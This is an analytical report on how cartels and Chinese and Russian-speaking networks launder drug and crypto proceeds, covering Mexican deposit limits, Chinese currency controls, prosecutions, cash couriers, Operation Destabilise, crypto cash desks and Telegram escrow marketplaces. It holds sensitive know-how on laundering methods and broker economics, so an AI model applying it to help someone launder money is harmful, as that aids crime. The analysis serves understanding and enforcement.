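Cartels sell dollars in the United States partly because of a Mexican rule. In June 2010 Mexico's finance ministry limited the dollar banknotes that Mexican banks may accept, to make laundering harder for the cartels, and it revised the limits in 2014. According to FinCEN, an individual can generally deposit $4,000 a month and a business in a border or tourist area $14,000, with exemptions for some firms. At the individual limit, one person would need more than 20 years to deposit $1 million. Because a cartel can't easily bank dollars it smuggles into Mexico, it does better to sell them in the United States to someone who will pay in pesos.

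China's currency controls also create demand for dollars. The government tightened them in 2016 after a surge of money left the country. Each citizen can convert renminbi into about $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year, and needs official approval to transfer renminbi abroad directly. According to FinCEN, people living in China also generally may not buy property in the United States. A family that wants a house in California therefore has a reason to pay a broker well above the market rate for dollars, even if it earned all its savings lawfully. Other buyers are avoiding Chinese taxes, and some may be hiding the proceeds of corruption.

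FinCEN concludes that these two sets of rules helped drive the rise of the Chinese networks and their business with the cartels. The rules create complementary incentives, and what some customers told banks about currency controls supports the conclusion. It is harder to say how much of the rise the rules explain. Only 741 of the 137,153 reports FinCEN studied refer to "capital flight" or "Chinese currency restriction", though bank staff often have no way to know why a customer wanted dollars.

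The cartels would also need launderers if China had no controls. If China lifted them, *b* would shrink towards zero, and the cartel in the example would have to pay at least 5%. The higher price might send some business back to other brokers, but the cartel would still have just as much cash to launder. Such rules can also move laundering to another country. When Mexico's limits made it harder to bank dollars there, the cartels responded by looking for launderers who worked in the United States.

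### A $92 million network and its bank accounts

Between April and July 2025, six members of a Chinese network pleaded guilty in North Carolina to laundering money. The network processed more than $92 million, some of it from sales of drugs that reached the United States mainly through Mexico. Prosecutors' accounts of the pleas show how many people it takes to deposit cash in banks.

Enhua Fang organised the work. According to EIN Presswire's *Final Three Members Charged in Prolific Chinese Money Laundering Scheme Plead Guilty*, another republished Justice Department release, she sent couriers around the country to collect cash and deposit it in the accounts of shell companies, which have no real business. She used encrypted messages to communicate with the drug traffickers and the network's operatives abroad, and often changed telephone numbers. When Fang was in China, Jianfei Lu coordinated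 the pickups and deposits. He also obtained false driving licences for the couriers.

EIN Presswire's *Three Members of a Prolific Chinese Money Laundering Organization Plead Guilty* covers the first three pleas. Maoxuan Xia was one of the busiest couriers, while Shao Neng Lin and Zhou Yu set up shell companies and ran their accounts.

| Defendant | Main role | What the defendant admitted |
|---|---|---|
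| Enhua Fang | Organiser | Laundering at least $90 million in under two years |
| Jianfei Lu | Manager and courier | Knowledge of and involvement in $25 million to $65 million |
| Shu Jun Zhen | Courier | Picking up and depositing nearly $25 million |
| Maoxuan Xia | Courier | Laundering more than $30 million in under two years |
| Shao Neng Lin | Shell company accounts | Receiving about $20 million |
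| Zhou Yu | Shell company accounts | Receiving about $20 million |

The amounts overlap, since the same dollar could pass from Xia to one of Lin's accounts on Fang's orders, and they add up to far more than $92 million. Fang's share alone comes to more than $3.7 million a month. All of it had to go through bank branches, where staff could question depositors and cameras could record them.

This evidence mostly concerns the dollar column of the earlier table. Fang's contacts abroad presumably arranged the matching payments in other currencies. All six defendants had pleaded guilty by 7 July 2025 (IRS, *Final three members charged in prolific Chinese money laundering scheme plead guilty*, 2025), and prosecutors said they had completely dismantled this cell of the network. The partners abroad were apparently not among the six. If they still had pesos and renminbi, they could look for another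 group in the United States to take in cash.

FinCEN summarises a California indictment in a case that investigators named Operation Fortune Runner. Prosecutors allege that Edgar Joel Martinez-Reyes travelled to Mexico in January 2021 to arrange a deal between members of the Sinaloa Cartel and money remitters with links to Chinese underground banking. They allege that more than $50 million in drug proceeds then flowed between the cartel's associates and the Chinese money exchanges.

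Associates delivered cash in the Los Angeles area, often hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time. The remitters allegedly gave some of it to customers who wanted dollars outside China's controls. They also bought property, luxury goods and cars to ship to China, and moved some of the proceeds through cryptocurrency. When customers accept banknotes, the network can avoid part of the work that Fang's couriers did, but the customers have to explain the cash themselves.

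### What the $312 billion counts

FinCEN's study of the Chinese networks uses 137,153 reports, covering about $312 billion in suspicious activity, that financial institutions filed between January 2020 and December 2024. Banks and credit unions filed 85% of them. Analysts selected the reports by searching for people with Chinese passports and for keywords that might indicate this kind of laundering, then removed false positives with software and by hand.

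The $312 billion is the total from reports that banks filed on activity they suspected, without needing proof of a crime. FinCEN does not claim that Chinese networks laundered this amount, though people sometimes quote the figure that way. The total can include attempted transactions, legal activity by a suspicious customer and updates to earlier reports. It can also count money both when it enters an account and when it leaves. For example, if someone deposits $100,000 in cash at one bank, transfers it to a second bank and buys a cashier's cheque there, the two banks' reports could add up to $400,000.

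A small number of very large reports make up most of the total. The average report covers about $2.3 million, but the median is about $86,000. If every report had been the median size, the total would have been around $12 billion. Institutions also reported some people many times. They filed 34 reports, covering more than $168 million, on one Chinese student and his company.

The true figure could also be higher in places, because the reports cover only what institutions noticed. Large cash deposits, the activity closest to what Fang's couriers did, appear in about a third of the reports but account for only a little over $33 billion. Reports involving real estate cover $53.7 billion. The two groups can overlap, because some people used cash deposits to buy property.

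Not all of this money comes from cartels, and FinCEN does not estimate their share. The networks also serve fraudsters, human traffickers, illegal marijuana growers and tax evaders, and many Chinese customers are moving lawful savings. Forty-three of the reports, covering $766 million, concern adult day care centres in New York, where banks suspected that some owners had billed insurers for care they never gave.

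FinCEN's choice of reports also limits what anyone can learn from them about who launders money. Its analysts found that the networks rely on Chinese passport holders in the United States, but they had started with reports about people with Chinese passports. The court cases are better evidence, and they include Americans such as Zhen and Lin. A Chinese student with unexplained cash may be a courier, or may have parents who used an underground bank to pay the tuition.

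The $312 billion does not measure cryptocurrency either. In the study, FinCEN mentions cryptocurrency only in passing, as one source of unusual deposits. A Senate Banking Committee document cites cryptocurrency figures from two tracing companies. Chainalysis found that Chinese networks processed over $16 billion in 2025, while TRM put the amount at more than $100 billion. Chainalysis counts Chinese-language services that it identifies on blockchains, so it covers a different group from FinCEN, although both use the abbreviation CMLN. These figures cannot sensibly be added to the $312 billion, and the wide gap between them suggests that the two companies also differ on what to count.

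### Where cryptocurrency comes in

According to FinCEN, a Chinese network can pay a cartel in cryptocurrency instead of pesos. The network then needs to obtain coins, and the cartel has to sell them if it wants pesos. The rest of the trade stays the same, because the network still has $1 million in American banknotes to sell to Chinese buyers.

*How Industrial-Scale Crypto Laundering Sustains Mexico's Synthetic Drug Trade* (Kay, 2025) describes one such deal. In May 2021, a man was driving about $600,000 in drug profits through Pasadena, California, to a house in the San Gabriel Valley. An intermediary for the Sinaloa Cartel had hired a Chinese broker known as "Dr. P" to turn the cash into cryptocurrency.

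Mexican brokers offer a similar service. Jose Manuel Martinez Gomez of Guadalajara arranged contracts to launder about $5.5 million and kept a percentage, according to the Justice Department. According to his plea document, published by lexingtonky.news (2025), a courier deposited the cash in a bank in the United States and notified Martinez, often with a picture of the deposit receipt. Martinez then directed the money, usually to cryptocurrency addresses. He worked for the Jalisco New Generation Cartel, one of Mexico's largest, and a judge sentenced him to 100 months in prison in June 2025, as the IRS's *Mexican national sentenced to 100 months in prison for laundering $5.4 million* (2025) reports.

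Unlike a mirror transfer, this method sends value across the border. The broker needs no stock of pesos and doesn't have to wait for an importer, but he leaves a record at the bank and another on the blockchain. Someone also has to sell the coins in Mexico.

Carlos Erick Vázquez González pleaded guilty on 4 September 2026 to laundering about $4 million in drug proceeds, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Mexican National Pleads Guilty in $4 Million Crypto Scheme* (2026). He received the money as cryptocurrency in a wallet he controlled and quickly moved the coins on to hide their origin. He then sold them in Mexico for US dollars and gave the cash to the broker who had arranged the collections, according to El Universal's *Mexicano se declara culpable de lavar 4 mdd del narcotráfico*. His commission was about $40,000, or 1%.

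The traffickers started with dollars in the United States and ended up with dollars in Mexico. To make this possible, Vázquez had to find people in Mexico who had about $4 million in dollars and preferred cryptocurrency. They may have been importers who wanted to pay suppliers in USDT, or other criminals. Because of Mexico's deposit limits, anyone there with a large amount of dollar banknotes has a reason to exchange them for something easier to move.

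On 19 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that three more Mexican brokers had pleaded guilty, according to Entre Líneas' *Se declaran culpables tres mexicanos de lavar dinero del narcotráfico en EU* (2026). One of the three, Eliomar Segura Torres, offered brokers contracts to collect the proceeds of fentanyl, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in US cities, including Lexington, Kentucky, according to Infobae's *Tres mexicanos se declararon culpables en Estados Unidos* (2026).

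Juan Carlos Michel Martínez and Manuel Ignacio Correa took charge of collecting and laundering the money. Once couriers had the cash, the two men gave instructions to send it on by cryptocurrency or bank wire. Each earned a percentage of what he successfully laundered.

The three admitted to a conspiracy that laundered millions of dollars, and each faces up to 20 years in prison. Segura Torres and Michel Martínez are due to be sentenced on 18 February 2027 and Correa on 4 March 2027, according to El Cronista's *3 Mexican nationals plead guilty to laundering millions of dollars*. The Independent's *Justice Department steps up pressure on cartels' financial networks* reported that Mexico had sent Segura Torres and Correa to the United States by early February 2026, along with other alleged money brokers. US prosecutors hope such defendants will explain how the money leaves American banks and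 help them charge people higher up.

Prosecutors say that brokers are turning to cryptocurrency as police close off other routes, and recent cases fit this claim. In August 2026 another Mexican broker, Daniel Gordiano Valenzuela, admitted arranging the return of $1,973,076 to Mexico by cryptocurrency or wire, according to the IRS's *Mexican national pleads guilty to laundering more than $1.9 million* (2026).

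But the Martinez, Vázquez and November cases all involve investigators in Lexington, and in the Martinez case undercover drug agents had infiltrated the network. Connected investigations like these can make a method look more common than it is. These brokers also used bank wires, and the amounts are small compared with the $92 million that Fang's network put into banks.

### One broker for cartels and coin thieves

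In these cases, drug traffickers had cash and their brokers turned it into coins, whereas coin thieves want to turn coins into cash. A broker who knows both can match them as Ana and Bruno match their customers, with one pool of cash and one pool of coins.

Suppose a trafficker brings a broker $500,000 in cash and wants USDT, while a thief brings 500,000 USDT and wants cash. The broker charges the trafficker 2% and the thief 5%. He gives the trafficker 490,000 USDT and the thief $475,000 and keeps the rest, worth $35,000. He needs almost no money of his own, and he doesn't have to sell coins through an exchange where someone might ask about them.

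The trafficker now holds stolen coins and the thief holds cash from drug sales, so each has exchanged evidence of his own crime for evidence of the other's. A trafficker who understands this will ask for coins with a cleaner history, and the broker will have to swap the stolen ones first or accept a lower price.

The arrangement also depends on where each client wants money. A hacker in Asia has little use for banknotes in Pasadena, but a Chinese network can pay him in renminbi received from its dollar buyers. It can then send his coins to Mexico to pay the cartel. The hacker takes the importer's place in the three-currency ring, and the network no longer needs to refill a peso pool.

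There is evidence for each half of this trade, but no case described here documents a single broker doing both. "Dr. P" agreed to supply coins for drug cash, and US authorities say Wu Huihui turned stolen coins into fiat money for North Korean hackers. FinCEN reports that Chinese networks take money from many unrelated kinds of criminals, partly because this gives them cash in more places. A network that already serves cartels and fraudsters would have an obvious reason to accept a hacker's coins if the discount covered the risk of a freeze.

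## Cash couriers and the handover of banknotes

A broker who swaps a hacker's cryptocurrency for a trafficker's cash has to send a courier to collect the banknotes from the trafficker's people and deliver them to someone who will count, store or spend them. Banknotes are much harder to move than cryptocurrency, and anyone who holds them along the way can steal them.

### The weight of a million dollars

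A US banknote weighs about a gram, whatever its value. A million dollars in hundred-dollar notes is 10,000 notes, or about 10 kilograms, which one person can carry in a small suitcase. Street drug sales bring in many smaller notes. In twenties, a million dollars is 50,000 notes, or about 50 kilograms. A machine that counts 1,000 notes a minute needs 10 minutes for the hundreds and 50 minutes for the twenties.

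A group smuggled almost £30 million in banknotes to the United Arab Emirates between 2017 and 2019, according to *Crime family who used corrupt airline check-in attendant*, by Britain's National Crime Agency. The couriers hid the notes among clothes and took up to five suitcases at a time. The weight of the bags was a problem, so an attendant at Manchester Airport, Emma Rauf, accepted those over the limit and told colleagues to do the same when she was off duty. One courier flew to and from Dubai 38 times in two years and declared £2.2 million over 14 arrivals, an average of about £157,000.

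Handling larger amounts of cash requires premises. Couriers regularly took bags of cash to a scrap jewellery company in Bradford, which at its peak processed £1.7 million in a day, according to UKNIP's *Two men sentenced over roles in £266m money laundering operation*. That is equivalent to 85,000 £20 notes. The launderers banked the money and bought gold with it, but a broker who pays in cryptocurrency also has to count the notes and may need somewhere to keep them until he finds a use for them. In an unconnected investigation in Northern Ireland, officers found about £2.6 million in sterling and euros at two businesses and two homes, the National Crime Agency (2025) reported.

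### Who handles the notes, and what they know

In October 2026 a judge in Glasgow jailed five men who had collected, stored and moved almost £20 million in the first half of 2020. *Five jailed in Glasgow Money Laundering Cash Operation Jailed case* (Turner, 2026) reports that Anthony Carroll Sr counted, stored and distributed the cash, and directed the other four. He recorded income of £4 million in January, £3 million in February, £2.6 million in March, about £4 million in April and £4.8 million in the first half of May. If the May money came in £20 notes, he received about 16,000 notes a day.

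Carroll answered to leaders who mostly lived overseas. He used EncroChat, an encrypted phone network that police infiltrated in 2020, to send them lists of the cash he held. None of the five men supplied or stored drugs, although most of the cash came from drug payments. The judge said they had all taken part knowingly.

Couriers who only drive from one meeting to the next probably know less. The National Crime Agency (NCA) says that some earn "a few hundred quid" and that many do not understand the risk they are taking, but a courier can misjudge the risk and still know that the money is criminal. The NCA's *Southampton man jailed for cannabis smuggling and violent disorder* (2026) describes a drug courier, 19-year-old Noah Barker, whom a gang recruited on Snapchat to bring suitcases from Thailand. He told investigators he knew they held cannabis or cocaine. The gang had promised him a free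 holiday and a payment, but never paid him. A cash courier who takes a job from strangers online could be cheated in the same way.

Fraudsters also use couriers for single collections. In June 2026 the FBI warned about investment scammers who send couriers when banks block a victim's transfers. Help Net Security's *Crypto scammers are sending couriers to victims' homes to collect cash* (2026) reports that the scammer persuades the victim to withdraw cash and arranges for someone to collect it at the victim's home or in a public place. The scammer gives the courier and the victim a sign so they can recognise each other. The scammer can organise this from another country, and the courier needs to know only where to go and whom to meet.

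### Operation Destabilise

The largest public case of cash exchanged for cryptocurrency is Operation Destabilise, which the NCA announced on 4 December 2024. OCCRP's *Crypto ‘Laundromat’ Tied to Russian Financial Sector and Cocaine Trade* (2024) reports that the agency called the case its biggest money laundering bust in a decade. The operation targeted two Russian-speaking networks, Smart and TGR, which worked together and had links in more than 30 countries.

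The National Crime Agency's *Operation Destabilise* describes a network that collected cash from drug gangs in Britain by courier and sent them cryptocurrency of about the same value. The gangs could then buy more drugs or firearms abroad without moving banknotes across a border. Investigators watched handovers across the country and saw matching amounts of cryptocurrency move almost immediately afterwards.

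The networks now had pounds in Britain to supply to clients who wanted them there. In March 2022 Smart's leader, Ekaterina Zhdanova, worked with members of TGR to move more than £2 million into the country for a Russian client who was buying property. They hid where the money came from and got around KYC checks.

Some of the networks' cryptocurrency came from cybercriminals. In 2021 Zhdanova laundered more than $2.3 million in suspected ransoms paid to Ryuk, a ransomware group that the NCA believes extorted at least £27 million from 149 British victims. Smart therefore served both hackers who had cryptocurrency and drug gangs who had cash. The NCA has not published evidence tracing a particular ransom to a drug gang's wallet, so the network may have kept the hackers' coins separate from those it sent to the gangs. But it had little reason to buy coins elsewhere if hackers were already supplying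 them.

Zhdanova and an associate, Khadzi-Murat Magomedov, brokered many of the deals. Nikita Krasnov arranged with courier networks in Britain to collect the cash and then had it converted. TGR's members received large amounts of cash on Zhdanova's behalf and provided the equivalent in cryptocurrency.

One courier network made handovers at 55 places in England, Scotland, Wales and the Channel Islands within four months, for at least 22 suspected criminal groups. Zhdanova and Krasnov directed one of its couriers, a man based in London, who helped launder more than £15 million. A court sentenced him to four years and four months in prison in 2022. Two other men in London managed a team of couriers that laundered more than £12 million in two and a half months, or about £160,000 a day. In 2024 they received prison sentences totalling more than ten years.

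The networks also turned cash into goods, as the peso brokers in Laredo did. Valeriy Popovych and Vitaliy Lutsak used criminal cash to buy vans and lorries in Britain, sold them in Ukraine and converted the profit into cryptocurrency, according to the National Crime Agency's November 2025 update. They had collected cash from Semen Kuksov, who took direction from Krasnov. A court sentenced Popovych and Lutsak to a combined 13 years for laundering £6 million.

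By the time of the first announcement, police had made 84 arrests and seized more than £20 million in cash and cryptocurrency. By November 2025 the totals had risen to 128 arrests and more than £25 million in Britain. The NCA's foreign partners had seized another $24 million and €2.6 million from the network. An Garda Síochána (2025), the Irish police, reported seizing more than €1.36 million in cash during 2025 in support of the investigation. This sum may be part of the €2.6 million.

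The network used hundreds of couriers in at least 28 British towns and cities, according to Kyiv Post's *UK Police Unveil Crypto-Laundering Network Funding Russian Invasion*. The 128 people arrested include organisers, so many couriers have presumably avoided arrest. The NCA has tried to reach them through messages on their phones and posters in English and Russian at motorway service stations and other places where they work.

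The United States sanctioned six senior members of Smart and TGR, and by November 2025 Zhdanova was in pre-trial detention in France. On 25 December 2024, three weeks after the first announcement, a company linked to TGR's leader, George Rossi, bought 75% of a bank in Kyrgyzstan. The NCA says the bank then handled cross-border payments for a Russian state-owned bank that supported military companies.

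The NCA's account of Smart's connection with Russian spies has changed slightly. In 2024 it said that the network had been used to fund espionage from late 2022 to summer 2023. A year later it said that people associated with Russian intelligence had attempted to fund agents through Smart in summer 2023. Both versions can be true, but the later one leaves open whether any money arrived.

### What the seizures cost

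The NCA said the networks often charged as little as 3%. It calculated that at that rate they would have to launder about £700 million for free to recover the £20 million that police had seized by December 2024. To recover £25 million, they would have to launder about £830 million for free.

The calculation assumes that the networks bore the losses. They probably did when police caught a courier after a handover, because the gang had usually received its cryptocurrency by then. If police seized the cash before the handover, the gang lost it. The calculation also treats the whole commission as profit. Networks that spent half of it on couriers and other expenses would need to launder twice as much.

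A single arrest can be expensive for a laundering network. When NCA officers arrested the courier Giorgi Tabatadze in April 2024, they found more than £750,000 in his car and home. At a 3% commission, a network would need to launder £25 million to earn that back, more than 11 times the £2.2 million he had helped to launder. He received three years in prison.

The investigation seems to have raised launderers' commissions in London. According to the NCA, members of the networks had doubts about working there by late 2022 and early 2023. In summer 2024, Russian-speaking launderers were charging "significantly higher" commissions there because the city had become a difficult place to operate. Higher commissions are better evidence of disruption than the number of arrests, since they suggest that launderers saw more risk or had fewer people willing to work. The NCA gives no figure for the increase.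 Its 2025 update refers to the same summer, so it does not show whether commissions kept rising after the second round of arrests, or whether gangs could find cheaper launderers elsewhere.

### Shops that hand out cash

Some off-ramps have a desk where customers can sell coins for banknotes. For the 2025 series *The Coin Laundry*, a reporter from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists visited more than a dozen of these desks in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates and witnessed over $130,000 in trades. The staff rarely asked for identification. At a desk in Kyiv, the reporter sold 1,200 USDT for $1,200 in cash, with no fee.

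The desk presumably profited by reselling the coins to customers who brought in cash. Nick Smart, of the blockchain analysis firm Crystal, told ICIJ that the desks have legitimate uses but also suit criminals because nobody asks questions. His team found that desks in Hong Kong processed at least $2.5 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024. If every trade had been settled in hundred-dollar notes, staff would have handled 25 million notes weighing 25 tonnes. The desks could have used far fewer notes, though, because they can pay out cash they took in earlier the same day.

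Some desks handle trades that seem too large to be only personal remittances. A back-room desk in Kyiv handled hundreds of thousands of dollars in USDT in about five weeks. Its average transaction was roughly $15,000, about twice the average annual salary in Ukraine, and some of its coins were linked to a sanctioned Russian service. One desk in Dubai could exchange up to 200,000 USDT for cash on the spot. An operator at another desk there admitted that the business sometimes received "fishy coins".

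Customers of regulated exchanges use these desks too. In July 2024 an account at a large US exchange sent more than $2.1 million in seven transfers to an address owned by a desk in Armenia. The exchange did not directly answer ICIJ's question about whether it knew what kind of business owned the address.

Investigators often cannot find out who runs a cash desk or where it is. Alona Katz, who leads the cryptocurrency unit of the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, said her team repeatedly traces scam victims' savings to what appear to be cash desks in Ukraine, but often gets no further because the tracing tools don't show this information. Richard Sanders, an American who volunteers for Ukraine's national police, tries to identify desks by trading at them in person and recording the crypto addresses they use. According to people familiar with the data, he has identified the owners of more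 than 11,200 addresses for users of Chainalysis's software. In Dubai, some desks changed addresses so often that his information went out of date within days or weeks.

ICIJ also found services that deliver cash by courier in London and several North American cities, and its Canadian partners reported on new crypto-to-cash shopfronts in Canada. One courier firm had received more than $14.8 billion in cryptocurrency since August 2022, according to Chainalysis. That total covers all of the firm's business, and nobody outside the firm appears to know how much involved couriers. A Toronto Star reporter sold the firm 2,000 USDT for cash without giving her name or showing identification. Experts said the trade probably broke Canadian anti-money laundering law.

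In October 2025 the same firm offered customers in New York $10,001 in cash for 9,757 USDT, about 2.5% more than the coins were worth. Pamela Clegg, a blockchain investigator, told ICIJ that an offer like this points to a criminal group with cash to get rid of. A lawful business would probably not pay 2.5% to avoid taking its cash to a bank. However, the offer was an advertisement, and the firm might have refused large amounts or tainted coins.

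Coins can evidently sell for more than their face value in a city with surplus drug cash, at least to a buyer who does not mind where they came from. By contrast, a dark web service charged 20% to send customers cash by post, according to Press.lv's *ФБР почти год отмывало крипту под именем Илона Маска*, a Russian-language report.

### What an organiser can do from a distance

Most of the planning can be done by message. Someone abroad can agree an amount with a gang, tell a courier where to go, send the coins and record the debt in the brokers' ledger. Zhdanova and Krasnov gave orders to a courier in London, and the National Crime Agency (NCA) did not say whether he had ever met them. In a cannabis smuggling case, eight of 22 suitcases contained Apple trackers, according to the NCA's *More couriers sentenced over £13.8 million cannabis importation attempt*. A tracker can show an organiser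 where a bag is, but not whether its contents are still inside. Investigators found that all eight trackers were connected to one Apple account, which linked the bags to each other.

A network that charges a small commission can lose few loads before it stops making a profit. Suppose it collects £100,000, sends the gang £97,000 in cryptocurrency and pays the courier £300. If it can use the notes at full value, it makes £2,700. If the notes disappear, it loses £97,300. It breaks even when it loses 2.7% of its loads, or about one in 37, from all causes, including theft and arrest. If it could sell the notes only at the New York rate, its profit would fall to about £260 a load, and it would break even at one lost load in 375. The London commission and the New York rate come from different businesses, so there may be no network that works at both prices.

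The courier in this example is carrying more than 300 times his pay, and an organiser he has never met can do little to stop him stealing it. The organiser can send smaller loads, but this requires more handovers, each of which police might see. He could also ask for a deposit, but someone willing to work for £300 is unlikely to have £100,000. Criminal groups often rely on people they know, or on the threat of violence.

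Theft is difficult to investigate from abroad, as the Dubai smuggling case shows. In October 2018 Rauf and her brother collected £406,500 and left it in the boot of her car outside their parents' house. Someone broke into the car and stole the money. The alleged organiser, who was in Dubai, asked the pair to take lie detector tests to prove that they had not taken it. The criminal who owned the money threatened to kill whoever was responsible, and a gunman later fired at the house while nobody was home.

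Fear also helps enforce debts between launderers and their clients. In another British case, four men received a total of 27 years in prison for laundering £23.4 million through cryptocurrency. UKNIP's *Four Men Jailed for Laundering £23.4m into Cryptocurrency in UK* reports that one message investigators recovered referred to kidnap and extortion as ways to enforce payment.

An organiser abroad is better protected against arrest than against theft. If police catch a courier, the organiser loses the notes and perhaps some messages, but can hire someone else. People can sometimes continue laundering even after they are arrested. Two members of the £23.4 million group laundered more than £4.5 million after their arrest in December 2019 by using other people's accounts.

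Surveillance is harder to deal with, because an organiser cannot see who is watching a car park in another country and an inexperienced courier may not notice. If officers watch a handover and a matching amount of cryptocurrency moves soon afterwards, they may be able to link a person they saw to a blockchain address. The organiser can keep sending the courier to new gangs for months while police identify each one.

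A counting machine can flag suspected counterfeits, but someone has to refuse them before the gang leaves and the organiser sends the coins. If the courier reports a shortage or forgeries later, the organiser has to decide whether the gang cheated or the courier swapped the notes. A video of the count would help, but the courier could still swap notes after he stopped filming.

Local managers reduce these problems. Carroll could count the cash himself before he reported it, and the two men in London could supervise several couriers for Krasnov. But a manager has to be trustworthy too, and police would get much more evidence from his records than from a driver who knows only his next stop.

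People who deal only online also cannot be sure who the other party is. The cash-by-post service belonged to Anurag Pramod Murarka, an Indian national whom a US court sentenced to ten years in prison. The FBI secretly took it over and ran it for almost 11 months, watching who used it while about $90 million in cryptocurrency passed through.

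## Online marketplaces where launderers are hired

Guarantee platforms are online marketplaces, mostly in Chinese and mostly on the messaging app Telegram, where launderers advertise and administrators hold deposits and payments in escrow. This makes it expensive for a launderer to cheat a customer who has never met him, but it wouldn't have helped Murarka's customers find out that they were dealing with the FBI. The best-known platforms are Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, and Xinbi Guarantee.

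### Deposits, escrow and reviews

A launderer selling on Xinbi must register with its administrators and pay a security deposit in USDT. The deposit is thousands of USDT for vendors of cybercrime services and tens of thousands for those who launder or cash out, according to *Xinbi Guarantee* (2026), a profile by TRM Labs, which sells tracing software. The administrators then give the vendor a separate channel, supervise the trades there, and hold each payment until the customer confirms delivery.

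If the vendor fails to deliver, the platform can compensate the customer from the vendor's deposit, as Tom Robinson explains in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. The platforms also settle disputes. Administrators who hold both the payment and the deposit can enforce a ruling without a court by paying one side.

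Escrow works best for a client who is selling coins. The platform can hold a hacker's USDT until he confirms that his cash or bank transfer has arrived. A fraudster whose victim pays by bank transfer needs that money converted into USDT. The vendor's recruits receive the victim's money, and the vendor owes the fraudster USDT. The platform cannot hold the balance of a recruit's bank account in escrow, so the fraudster has to rely on the vendor's deposit.

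Suppose the vendor has a deposit *D*, holds *H* of his customers' money, and expects to earn *V* if he stays in business. If he runs off, he gains *H* and loses *D* + *V*, so he comes out ahead when *H* is greater than *D* + *V*. With a hypothetical deposit of $30,000 and expected profits of $60,000, he has a financial incentive to run off once he holds more than $90,000.

Good reviews increase *V*, because a vendor who cheats has to rebuild his reputation. Vendors collect ratings, post testimonials and display piles of cash, according to the Chainalysis chapter in Asia Times. A photograph of cash is weak evidence, since it shows only that somebody had the notes when it was taken. A familiar username isn't much better, because vendors can trade usernames. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) reports that the security firm Recorded Future found at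 least 100 Telegram usernames bought and sold by Tajin Group, a Chinese-speaking crew that sells phishing, stolen card data and laundering. A deposit is stronger evidence, because a vendor who abandons it loses money, while changing his username costs him little.

Launderers share these markets with thousands of other merchants. Some sell stolen personal data and the technology for fake investment sites. Others sell tasers and electrified shackles, which scam compounds use on trafficked workers. A compound manager can therefore use the same market to buy a list of potential victims and hire someone to launder the money taken from them.

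Sources disagree about how closely vendors are tied to one platform. According to IntelFusions, the marketplaces let a vendor use only one at a time, and Tajin Group stopped trading on a smaller platform before it opened on Xinbi around May 2026. Chainalysis says most vendors advertise on several platforms and don't depend on any of them. Perhaps some platforms enforce the rule and others don't, or vendors advertise on several but put up a deposit on only one.

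### Six kinds of launderer for hire

Chainalysis analysts read posts by Chinese-language vendors and sorted the services into six types. The table also shows whether each type tends to gather coins from many wallets into fewer or split them among more.

| Type | What it offers | Coins | Days to first $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running-point brokers | Accounts rented from recruits, to receive and forward money | Gather | 843 |
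| Money mules, or "motorcades" | Chains of accounts and wallets, and exchanges between coins and fiat money | Split | 1,277 |
| Informal OTC desks | Purchase and sale of coins without KYC | Gather | 1,136 |
| "Black U" services | Tainted coins at a discount, and automatic swaps | Split | 236 |
| Gambling services | Bets, some on fixed results, that help explain sudden wealth | Gather | Not reached |
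| Money movement services | Mixing coins and swapping them for others | Split | 1,790 |

The "U" in "Black U" stands for USDT. These services mostly operate outside the guarantee platforms, so the six types cover more than the trade on Huione and Xinbi. The types also overlap. For example, a motorcade whose dealers meet customers in person to exchange coins for cash does much the same job as an OTC desk.

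The day counts in the last column are approximate. Each count starts when the earliest address Chainalysis knows of in that category first received money, so the 236-day figure for Black U will increase if analysts find an older address.

Many Black U services have nearly identical websites and Telegram channels. Chainalysis suggests that they are either parts of one organisation or members of a coordinated network. Unrelated operators could also have bought the same website from the same developer. Police might close many services at once by arresting the heads of a single organisation, but arresting a web developer would not immediately close any.

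### What Chainalysis counted

Chainalysis estimates that the six types received $16.1 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day, through 1,799 active wallets. It estimates that more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency was laundered on blockchains that year, so the Chinese-language services handled about a fifth of the total. The average wallet received almost $9 million, but this is a poor measure of the size of a typical business because one service can use many wallets.

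Analysts link an address to a service, for instance because a vendor has published it, and then add up what the address received. Chainalysis calls the total a lower bound because it excludes services its analysts haven't identified. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its year-old estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency received in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from vendors and similar businesses, including those that operated through Huione.

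The $16.1 billion is a lower bound for the services' business, but the criminal proceeds could be smaller because some customers are moving lawful savings out of China, and coins that pass from a running-point broker to another laundering service may be counted twice. Thomson Reuters' *Crypto crime forensics evolve* also reports that academics have tested only a tiny sample of the firm's data in a peer-reviewed study.

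Chainalysis also says that money flowing into these networks has grown 7,325 times faster since 2020 than money flowing into centralised exchanges. This comparison is nearly meaningless, because the networks Chainalysis had identified in 2020 were handling almost nothing. If the flow into exchanges had doubled, for example, the flow into the networks would have grown about 7,326-fold, from only $2.2 million to $16.1 billion.

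Some of the growth may be existing laundering that analysts can now see. Chris Urben of the investigations firm Nardello & Co told Chainalysis that Chinese launderers have rapidly switched to cryptocurrency from *fei qian* and other informal methods. Blockchain estimates don't include debts recorded in a broker's private ledger. If the broker starts settling those debts in USDT, the estimates rise even though he is laundering no more than before.

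### Why TRM's total is so much larger

TRM Labs says that Chinese-language escrow and laundering services received more than $103 billion in 2025, over six times the Chainalysis figure. Most of the difference comes from what the two firms count. Chainalysis leaves out the guarantee platforms because they provide advertising and escrow but don't control the laundering. TRM includes them, along with Huione Pay, a payment company in the same group as Huione Guarantee. The money laundering chapter of TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives these amounts for the largest services.

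| Business | Received, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Huione Pay | 73.0 |
| Haowang Guarantee | 7.3 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | 5.9 |
| Tudou Guarantee | 3.0 |

The four add up to $89.2 billion, of which Huione Pay accounts for $73.0 billion. Huione Pay's figure probably covers more than one year, because TRM introduces the breakdown as a description of 2024 and 2025. According to TRM, Huione Pay's monthly receipts peaked at about $4.7 billion in July 2025, and twelve months at that level would come to only $56.4 billion. The same report says that the whole Huione Group received over $39.6 billion in 2025. If the $103 billion also covers more than one year, the two firms' estimates for 2025 are closer than they appear.

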